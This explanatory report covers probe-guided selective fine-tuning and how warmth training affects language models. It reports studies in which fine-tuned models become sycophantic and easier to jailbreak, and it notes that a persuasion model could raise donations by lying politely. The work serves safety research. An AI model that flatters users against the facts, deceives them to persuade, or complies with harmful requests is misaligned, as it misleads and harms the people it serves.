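# Using Interpretability Probes to Choose Which Parts of a Language Model to Fine-Tune for Safety

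## How probes, LoRA and frozen parameters work

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a new task, tone or body of knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some of those changes can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests.

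One proposed remedy is to examine the model with probes before training it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its style or toxicity, from the numbers the model computes internally while processing that text. If probes predict the property well from some parts of the model and poorly from others, their scores could guide which parts to train and which to leave unchanged. To show that the probes help, training the parts they select should work better than both ordinary fine-tuning and a matched control, which applies the same treatment to an equal number of parts chosen at random or from elsewhere in the model. The control is needed because training only a small portion of a model limits the damage whichever portion is chosen.

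### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

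h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts have added to it. This is why it makes sense to speak of a single part's contribution.

The attention step moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each head works internally with vectors of 128 numbers, and another matrix maps its output to the stream's 4,096. Probes on individual heads generally read the 128 numbers.

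The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), treats each token separately. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* as a pair of weight vectors. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates on the current residual stream, and the second is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by that activation. Many recent models add a gate between the two, but a neuron can still be thought of as a detector joined to an output.

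In this report, a "component" is any part of the model that can be trained or frozen separately, whether a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Weights stay the same from one text to the next, while activations are the numbers that those weights produce for a particular text. Probes read activations and fine-tuning changes weights, so using probes to guide fine-tuning requires inferring from the activations which weights to change. Most of the difficulties below come from that inference.

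### From a probe to a ranking of heads

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a learned number. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and the sigmoid function converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies.

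To choose heads, researchers first collect labelled examples, preferably in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. For example, to find heads that respond to literary style, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, had GPT-4 rewrite each stylised answer in plain modern language with the same meaning. Researchers then run every example through the model and save each head's output, usually at the last token. They train one probe per head on four fifths of the examples and test it on the remaining fifth. Finally, they rank the heads by this validation accuracy and keep the top K.

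Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) popularised this recipe in *Inference-Time Intervention*, which introduced a method for making models more truthful. They probed every head of LLaMA-7B using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. The method then steers the model as it writes by adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head and nothing to the others. Each vector points in that head's "truthful" direction, and its length is proportional to how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction.

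On that 2023 model, the main score (truthfulness multiplied by informativeness) rose from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. Steering all heads, at the best strength for that variant, reached only 35.4 per cent, so selecting heads clearly helped. This comparison doesn't show whether probe accuracy was the right basis for the selection, since another way of picking the same number of heads might have done as well. The probe was more useful for finding heads than for choosing the direction to steer them in. Steering along w gave 34.8 per cent, while steering along the difference between the average truthful and average false activation gave 42.3 per cent.

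*IDEEA* (2026) still uses this recipe. It fits a linear classifier to each head and steers only the top K by held-out accuracy, on the grounds that steering a chance-level head only injects noise. How informative the ranking is depends a good deal on the property being probed. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, probed the heads of Llama-3.1-8B for five kinds of security flaw in code. No head reached 65 per cent accuracy for one flaw, while 960 of the 1,024 heads did for another. Ranking the heads therefore helps little for the first flaw, and the choice of K is close to arbitrary for the second. *LocUS* (2026), which uses Li and colleagues' ranking as its baseline, also found high probe accuracy spread broadly across heads and layers.

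Picking the best of many scores also favours heads that score well by luck. Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads carries any useful information, that they are independent of one another, and that the validation set has 200 examples, half of each class. Each probe's predictions are then equivalent to 200 coin tosses, so its expected accuracy is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 1,024 accuracies is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the best head scores about 61 per cent by chance. The top 48 would average about 57 per cent.

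Larger validation sets shrink the effect. Li and colleagues had nearly 1,200 validation examples, so by the same calculation the best head would reach about 55 per cent by chance, far below 83.3. But small sets do occur in practice. Yan and Yao had about 400 pairs for three of their five flaws, which leaves roughly 160 validation examples. These figures are only a guide, because real heads are not independent. A simple check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the entire ranking, which shows how high the best head scores by chance. Another is to score the selected heads on examples not used to select them.

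### Why a high score does not show use

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why even a head that passes both checks may have no influence on the behaviour in question. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the target property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Or the information may be present, left over from earlier processing, but not used by any later layer. A very flexible probe can also construct the answer from noise, which is one reason to prefer a linear probe. They recommend comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, in which the inputs have random labels, and reporting the difference.

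A control task shows whether the information is really present. Whether the model uses it is a causal matter, and finding out requires interfering with the model. The bluntest way is ablation: set a head's output to zero, or to its average, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a finer version that removes only what the probe reads. For a single direction w the operation is

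h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of the activation lying along w and leaves the rest in place. If the model's output stays the same, high probe accuracy was no sign of use, and this is what *Amnesic Probing* found in some cases.

Activation patching inserts information into a model's computation. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output shifts towards that of the first input, the copied activation had a causal effect. A researcher can also copy an activation from one model into another, for instance from a model before fine-tuning into the same model afterwards.

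Both tests can miss components that the model uses. Transformers often carry the same information along several routes, so removing one component may change nothing even when the model normally relies on it. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one.

Yan and Yao ranked the same heads by probe accuracy and by causal effect in a study of code security. To measure causal effect, they zeroed heads one at a time and recorded how far each removal reduced the model's preference for the safe version of a program over the vulnerable one. The rank correlation between the two measures was at most 0.072 in size for every flaw, and the most influential head for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. They tested only the 256 heads with the highest probe scores, so the result shows that probe rank had almost no relation to influence within the top quarter,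 but not whether the top quarter as a whole matters more than the rest. The order within that quarter is what matters to anyone keeping only the top 16 or 32 heads. Steering heads chosen by probe reduced vulnerable code by 14.6 points less, on average, than steering heads chosen by causal effect. *COMPASS* (2026) reports a similar outcome for short mathematics problems, where steering the heads that best decoded correctness gave little or no improvement and sometimes made results worse.

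Genadi and colleagues' results on sycophancy are more favourable to probes, at least in part. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, probes on the MLP layers reached 97.3 per cent accuracy. Yet steering with those probes lowered the share of answers the model got right after the user objected, from 42.6 per cent to 39.6 per cent. Steering attention heads chosen by probe accuracy raised that share to 53.6 per cent. Probe scores therefore cannot simply be compared across component types, but ranking only the heads by probe accuracy can still identify useful ones.

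Some experiments work below the level of heads and neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that tries to pull these apart. It expands an activation vector into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the original vector from the few that are active. Its training penalises two things at once:

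loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z is the list of features, and λ sets how strongly the penalty favours short lists. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The decomposition is only approximate. Barez and colleagues cite cases where 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder never, or almost never, became active.

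Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used such features to analyse a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's w, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The two top lists shared only about 12 per cent of their members. Removing 16 features from the shared group flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. On held-out data the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. In this experiment, choosing features by probe alignment worked much better than choosing at random, but it was a poor substitute for measuring their effect directly.

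How one fits the probe matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a continuous quantity, in one case a person's birth year from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Measured along the directions in which the activations vary independently of one another, the weight a probe places on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

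where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With λ at zero, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a trace of accidental covariance.

They tested this by replacing the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the value from another person, then checking whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. With the unregularised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for causal effect. Ordinary held-out testing would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, but it did not in a toy transformer where they ran the same comparison. Their theory doesn't cover the yes-or-no classifiers used in the head-ranking recipe, so the finding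 only suggests that those might have the same problem.

Barez and colleagues conclude that probing is most useful for generating hypotheses, which causal tests then confirm or reject. They also point out that locating a mechanism and validating it causally does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. Causal validation may therefore not be enough for choosing what to fine-tune, since a head that drives one behaviour may not be the best place to train a different one.

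### LoRA, freezing and gradient masking

Once the components are chosen, training has to be limited to them. Each training step computes a gradient for every trainable weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. Freezing a weight means leaving it out of this process. Training software makes it easy to freeze an entire matrix or layer.

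Heads and neurons are more awkward to train selectively because they occupy slices of larger matrices. Gradient masking computes the gradient for the full matrix, then multiplies it by a mask with ones at the chosen weights and zeros everywhere else. Some training algorithms also shrink every weight a little at each step, whatever its gradient. The mask has to block that shrinkage too, or the weights meant to stay fixed will change.

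LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes a different route. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it because retraining and storing a separate copy of a very large model for every task was too expensive. It keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it:

W + (alpha/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank (the narrow dimension they share), and alpha is a constant that sets the scale of the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before when training begins. After training, the scaled product can be added into W, so the model runs as fast as it did originally. The learned matrices together form the adapter.

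The saving is easy to work out for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16:

| What is trained | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| B | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| A | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| The LoRA adapter (B and A) | 65,536 + 65,536 | 131,072 |

The adapter has 1/128 as many trainable parameters as the matrix, or about 0.8 per cent.

LoRA can change almost every entry of the combined matrix, because the product BA is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and in general nearly all its entries are nonzero. The low rank limits the variety of the change. At rank 16, the adapter responds to at most 16 independent directions in its input and writes along at most 16 in its output. LoRA has no mechanism to keep those directions away from the ones that safety depends on.

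Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can be applied to any subset of a model's weight matrices. In their own experiments, they adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLPs. In the standard design, all the heads in a layer share one query matrix, so an ordinary adapter on that matrix affects every head. The proposal for persuasion and negotiation therefore needs an extra step to confine LoRA to a single head.

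A frozen head can still produce different output after fine-tuning, because it computes that output from the residual stream, and fine-tuning may change what earlier layers write there. A frozen component that refusal depends on can therefore stop supporting refusal. A probe fitted before fine-tuning has the same problem, since its w and b stay fixed while the activations it reads may change.

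## Training a model to be warmer, and what it costs in safety

A developer can make an assistant friendlier by taking ordinary conversations, rewriting the answers in a warmer tone without changing their content, and fine-tuning the model on the result. Tone seems like the easiest thing to change in a model without side effects. If this fine-tuning did no harm, there would be little reason to look for the components that carry style.

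Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth training on five models from 2024, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning. They trained the four open models with LoRA at rank 8 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then tested each after two epochs (passes through the data).

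To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score called SocioT Warmth. It compares the probability that GPT-2, a small older model, gives a text after a friendly introduction and after a distant one:

warmth = log p(text | "The friend said") − log p(text | "The stranger said")

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models more often went along with a user's mistaken belief, which is a form of sycophancy.

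The warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, terse style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the team concluded that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, probably caused the damage.

That control leaves out the simplest comparison, training on the original answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three open models of about 8 billion parameters and nearly 16,000 ShareGPT conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on either the original or the warm answers lowered accuracy on common misconceptions from 74 to 65 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39 to 25 per cent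 with the original answers but rose to 41 per cent with the warm ones. Trivia accuracy fell by 6 points with the warm answers and 2 with the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual tests.

The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold answers in the first study, whereas older versions of ChatGPT wrote the original answers in the second. Whatever the explanation, an experiment on selective fine-tuning needs the untouched conversations as a control. Without them, a method could appear to prevent harm from warmth when the conversations themselves caused the harm.

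Larger and newer models also show a tension between kindness and candour. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

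*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training data weakened refusal in some of 138 fine-tuned models. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) tested whether training for warmth also weakens refusal. They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 ShareGPT examples, using the same warm rewriting as Ibrahim and colleagues. Their main test was 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. They counted the model as having complied (a successful jailbreak) if its response contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases.

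Cheung and Yang's proposed remedy changes the training conversations and leaves LoRA free to alter every layer. They guess that warmth and compliance go together because the user in ordinary chat data is usually pleasant and the warm assistant usually does what the user wants, so the data contains few examples of warmth without compliance. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, a personality that psychologists call low in agreeableness. GPT-4o then rewrote the assistant's answers to stay warm and calm. An intermediate version changed only the user's messages.

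The percentages below are jailbreak success rates, so lower is safer.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 38.0 | 40.3 | 60.7 | 95.7 |
| Warm answers | 51.7 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 56.3 |
| Blunt users, original answers | 18.0 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Blunt users, warm and calm answers | 42.3 | 41.3 | 26.7 | 27.7 |

Warmth training made two of the four models easier to jailbreak and the other two harder. Llama complied with nearly everything before training, so training could not make it much easier to jailbreak. The result for SmolLM3 and Qwen still differs from the unchanged refusal rates in Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier study, possibly because Cheung and Yang trained more aggressively, with a learning rate 20 times higher and a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 8.

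In the two models that became less safe, the full remedy recovered about 68 per cent of the loss for SmolLM3 (9.3 of 13.7 points) and 88 per cent for Qwen (7.7 of 8.7). Neither recovery is statistically significant after correcting for the testing of four models. With 300 prompts and rates near 45 per cent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4 points. In a further experiment on mental-health conversations, warmth training raised Qwen's rate from 51 to 74 per cent and the remedy lowered it to 66, a recovery of about a third. Before warmth training, Qwen's rate was 40.3 per cent in the first experiment and 51 per cent in this one. That difference of 10.7 points is larger than the 8.7-point rise that warmth training caused in the first experiment.

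A second test used 265 prompts, many of them built around persuasion or role-play. The untouched SmolLM3 gave harmful responses 67.2 per cent of the time, rising to 76.6 per cent after warmth training and falling to 62.3 per cent with the remedy. For Qwen, the rate was 78.5 per cent for the untouched model, 32.1 per cent after plain warmth training and 37.7 per cent with the remedy. Warmth training therefore apparently made Qwen far safer on this test but less safe on the other. That is hard to believe, and an obvious possible explanation is that the phrase detector is unreliable.

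### What the remedy does and does not establish

Cheung and Yang describe the remedy as working without safety labels. But they instruct GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing. The instructions for ordinary warm rewriting include neither. The full remedy therefore differs from the baseline in two ways, and the improvement could come from either.

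The version with blunt users and original answers avoids this problem, and it gave lower jailbreak rates than plain warmth training on all four models. But there was no version with the original users and original answers to compare it with, so the gain might come from the blunt users or from leaving out the warm answers.

Cheung and Yang's probe analysis only weakly supports the explanation that warmth training causes harm by linking warmth to compliance. They estimated a direction for each trait in each model's activations and measured the angle between the two. Plain warmth training moved the directions further apart in every model, including the two that became easier to jailbreak. If the explanation were right, the directions should have moved closer together.

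By the SocioT score, Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth from the remedy as from the plain warm answers (0.017 against 0.030, and 0.013 against 0.028), so part of their extra safety may reflect weaker training. SmolLM3 gained about the same from both, and Qwen gained more from the remedy. The score is doubtful, however. When Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers for empathy, SocioT matched the raters' ordering in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o as a judge.

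Even so, a method that trains selected heads should outperform ordinary LoRA trained on the rewritten conversations, not just LoRA trained on the original conversations, which caused the problem. Rewriting requires no probes or access to the model's internals, and it works through any fine-tuning service that accepts custom data. The two methods could also be combined. Other changes to the data may work as well. When Shi and colleagues matched the training examples to the skills they tested and varied the tone by subject, reserving warmth for emotional support, the share of safe answers rose from 81 to 89 per cent on Llama but fell from 93 to 85 per cent on Qwen3.

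### Comparing methods at equal performance

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a safety score means little without a measure of what the model learned, since a model that isn't fine-tuned loses no safety.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer insurance questions. It compares ordinary LoRA with a method that trains only a few selected heads, giving each 1,000 training steps.

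| Invented model | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 40% | 5% |
| Ordinary LoRA, 1,000 steps | 70% | 15% |
| Selected heads, 1,000 steps | 52% | 9% |
| Ordinary LoRA, 400 steps | 52% | 9% |
| Selected heads, 3,000 steps | 70% | 15% |

Selecting heads only slowed the training down. After 1,000 steps, the selective method had added 4 points of harm, compared with 10 for ordinary LoRA, but it had also gained only 12 points of accuracy, compared with 30. Stopping ordinary LoRA at 400 steps gives the same accuracy and harm as the selective method, without any selection. Training the selected heads for longer closes the accuracy gap but also brings the harm back. The selection would have had a real benefit if the last row had shown 8 per cent harmful answers.

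To compare methods, one has to measure several checkpoints of each and compare those with similar accuracy, because harm in real models doesn't rise in fixed proportion to accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell while accuracy kept improving. Dividing added harm by added accuracy is therefore not enough to compare real models, although it gives one third for every trained model in the table.

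Their results include a case similar to the invented one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the adapter after training to bring it closer to the changes that safety training made.

| Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
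| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version kept only about a sixth of the accuracy that LoRA had gained. The most accurate version kept nearly all of it and gave less than half as many harmful answers as LoRA, so in this case SafeLoRA was still safer at similar accuracy. On science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than LoRA (69.9 against 74.1 per cent) and gave more harmful answers (6.7 against 3.6).

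*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reported that LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does, but this might only mean that LoRA learns less of the new task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the two methods when they fit the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less, except at some high learning rates.

### Incoherent answers, misleading judges and luck

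A model can become accurate on a new task and lose the ability to answer other questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's automated safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains nothing harmful. A detector that looks for refusal phrases would make the same mistake. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, because high values indicate this kind of failure. Reading a sample of the answers also helps detect it.

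Judges also differ in what they count as safe. A model can answer a dangerous question with general warnings, neither refusing nor giving a criminal much help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers with Llama Guard and with a classifier for compliance, and for Llama-3.2-1B the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar disagreement, in which freezing layers lowered unsafe-output scores without restoring refusal. Results also depend on which questions are asked. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

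Warm models are especially hard to score for safety because refusals often begin with an apology. A phrase detector that searches for "I'm sorry" will count a sympathetic opening as a refusal even if harmful instructions follow. Language models used as judges can also be misled by apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 such judges pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic answer as safer almost every time, and most of the other judges also tended to prefer it. The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, but adding apologies to one model's answers still moved its win rate by up to 15 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in the warmth experiments.

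High agreement with people on a standard test set is only limited evidence that an automated judge is reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with more than 6,600 human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts, and their accuracy often fell close to chance. Another automated judge had already counted all of those responses as successful jailbreaks, correctly or not, so the sample was harder than usual. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges more reliable on overt violence than on bad financial advice. Using two judges with different designs, and having people label a sample from every method under comparison, would catch many of these errors.

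The remaining problem is that results vary by chance. Fine-tuning uses a random seed, a number that determines things such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B five times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the resulting models complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests. The same model can also respond differently each time it answers a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying across repeated runs for 19.4 per cent of prompts at a common randomness setting, and for 7.8 per cent at the lowest one.

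Each method should get its own search over learning rate, LoRA rank and number of epochs, with the same budget, because a setting that suits ordinary LoRA may undertrain a handful of heads. The search should use different safety questions from the final test, because the safest of 20 checkpoints will look good partly by chance, just as the best of 1,024 probes does. Results for a matched control also depend on which heads are randomly chosen, so it needs more than one random draw.

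## The proposal for probe-guided LoRA in persuasion and negotiation

A system built to persuade or negotiate has to vary its manner more than an ordinary assistant does. It might speak gently to a hesitant donor and firmly to a hard bargainer, but it should stay civil and safe with both. *Probing-Guided Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Balancing Linguistic Adaptation and Safety* (Manyana Tiwari, 2025) proposes using probes to train a model to vary its manner without making it less safe. Tiwari calls the method PG-PEFT, after parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA.

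The proposal is a three-page extended abstract for a workshop held in Vienna in July 2025. It lists expected results but no actual ones. The conference page for the talk has no video or poster, and no full version appears to have followed by December 2026. It is therefore still a hypothesis that PG-PEFT will be safer than standard LoRA at the same level of adaptation, though this is the right comparison.

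Tiwari objects that standard LoRA optimizes one overall objective without regard to what each part of the model does, so it may amplify unsafe tendencies while it improves the style. This can happen, but *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several PEFT methods on several model families and found no consistent effect on safety. LoRA improved safety in six of 11 categories of harm. P-Tuning, which learns extra input vectors and leaves all the model's own weights frozen, reduced safety in all 11. Freezing weights evidently doesn't guarantee safety, and a test of PG-PEFT would first have to show that standard LoRA makes the model less safe on the chosen tasks.

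### The two stages

The first stage produces what Tiwari calls a functional map. It runs the model on persuasion contexts, such as an empathetic and an assertive persona, and on prompts that test safety. It then probes individual attention heads or MLP layers, following Li and colleagues' method. One set of probes tests for language that suits the context, and the other tests for unsafe output such as toxicity or bias. The map records which components score well for each property.

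The second stage fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a combined objective: success at the task, adaptation to the context, and low toxicity. Tiwari gives two ways to use the map:

- Targeted intensity scaling trains every component but varies the strength of the LoRA update, through the learning rate or alpha. Components linked to adaptation get a stronger update and those linked to safety a weaker one.
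- Selective application puts LoRA only on the components critical to adaptation and freezes the safety-critical ones.

The baseline is standard LoRA with the same combined objective, on Llama-3.1-8B. The plan covers two tasks and three safety benchmarks.

| Dataset | What it contains | Use in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | Conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity | Persuasion rate and size of donation |
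| DealOrNoDeal | Negotiations over how to divide a set of items | Value of the deal and rate of agreement |
| ALERT | Prompts covering many kinds of risk | Safety of the answers |
| ToxiGen | Statements about social groups, many hostile without using slurs | Implicit toxicity |
| CrowS-Pairs | Pairs of sentences that differ in how far they fit a stereotype | Social bias |

Tiwari would also measure adherence to the persona, toxicity as scored by a classifier, training time and the number of trained parameters. The proposal includes no test for manipulation, so a model that politely lied about what a charity does could raise more money and still score well on all three safety benchmarks. The proposal also lacks a matched control.

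The abstract doesn't specify most of the practical choices, including how many components to select, what score makes a component critical, and how to weight the parts of the objective. It also doesn't explain how to train on persuasion success. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, but whether a person donates depends on how they respond to a whole conversation. Training on donations would need a simulated donor, a model that predicts donations, or a set of conversations ranked by outcome.

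The probing stage has some precedent. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found that linear probes could detect persuasion success, the persuader's rhetorical strategy and the listener's personality from a model's activations. Persuasive cues clustered in the middle turns of human conversations but in the last one or two turns of model-written conversations. Probes fitted to human dialogues in PersuasionForGood might therefore target the wrong turns when the model is the persuader.

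The map could also draw on causal evidence, though Tiwari leaves causal probing to future work. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to find components of Llama-3.1-8B that causally influence emotional expression in negotiation. They then steered the model's activations rather than fine-tuning it.

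### Confining LoRA to one head

How to confine LoRA to one head's slice depends on which matrix the slice belongs to.

| Matrix in each layer | Size | One head's share | How to confine LoRA to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 rows | Train only the matching 128 rows of B |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 columns | Set the other columns of A to zero and train only the matching 128 |
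| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 128 rows, shared by four heads | Not possible for a single head |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 128 rows, shared by four heads | Not possible for a single head |

The query matrix helps determine which tokens each head attends to. Each row of the LoRA update BA is the matching row of B multiplied by A. B starts as all zeros, so if gradient masking lets only one head's 128 rows change, the other rows stay at zero and the update does not change the other heads' query weights. A needs no mask because it affects the model only through those 128 rows. At rank 16, this means training 2,048 numbers in B and 65,536 in A.

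The output matrix maps the results of all 32 heads, laid end to end, to the residual stream. Each head occupies a set of columns, and each column of BA is B multiplied by the matching column of A. Because A starts with random numbers, freezing the other heads' columns of A does not stop their columns of BA from changing when B is trained. For example, with two heads of one number each and an adapter of rank 1, A might start as (0.3, −0.2) and B as (0, 0). To train only the first head, a researcher freezes the −0.2. If training then moves B to (1, 2), the second head's column of BA becomes (−0.2, −0.4), which changes that head's contribution to the stream even though its entry in A stayed fixed. The researcher can prevent this by setting that entry to zero at the start and keeping it there. Another solution is to start this matrix's adapter with A at zero and B random, so that masking A's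 gradient is enough.

Keys and values present a different problem. Keys determine which tokens a head's query matches, and values carry the information the head then collects. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 attention heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, an arrangement that makes the model faster to run. Four query heads share each set, so any change to a key or value slice reaches all four. For this reason Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, count only the query and output slices as a head's own weights.

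A head trained in this way can learn to attend to different tokens and to write something different with the values it collects, but it can't change the values themselves. The sharing also affects the map, because the four heads in a group are likely to have related probe scores. The 128 numbers that a probe reads from a head are a weighted average of value vectors, and all four heads average the same vectors with different weights. A style head may well be in the same group as a toxicity-linked one, and training the group's values would change both.

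The rule for attention heads also applies to MLP neurons. Each neuron has its own row in the two matrices that determine how strongly it activates, so one trains only the matching row of B. It has its own column in the matrix that writes to the residual stream, so the other columns of A must be zero. Tiwari mentions whole MLP layers, which need no masking.

### Head-restricted adapters in practice

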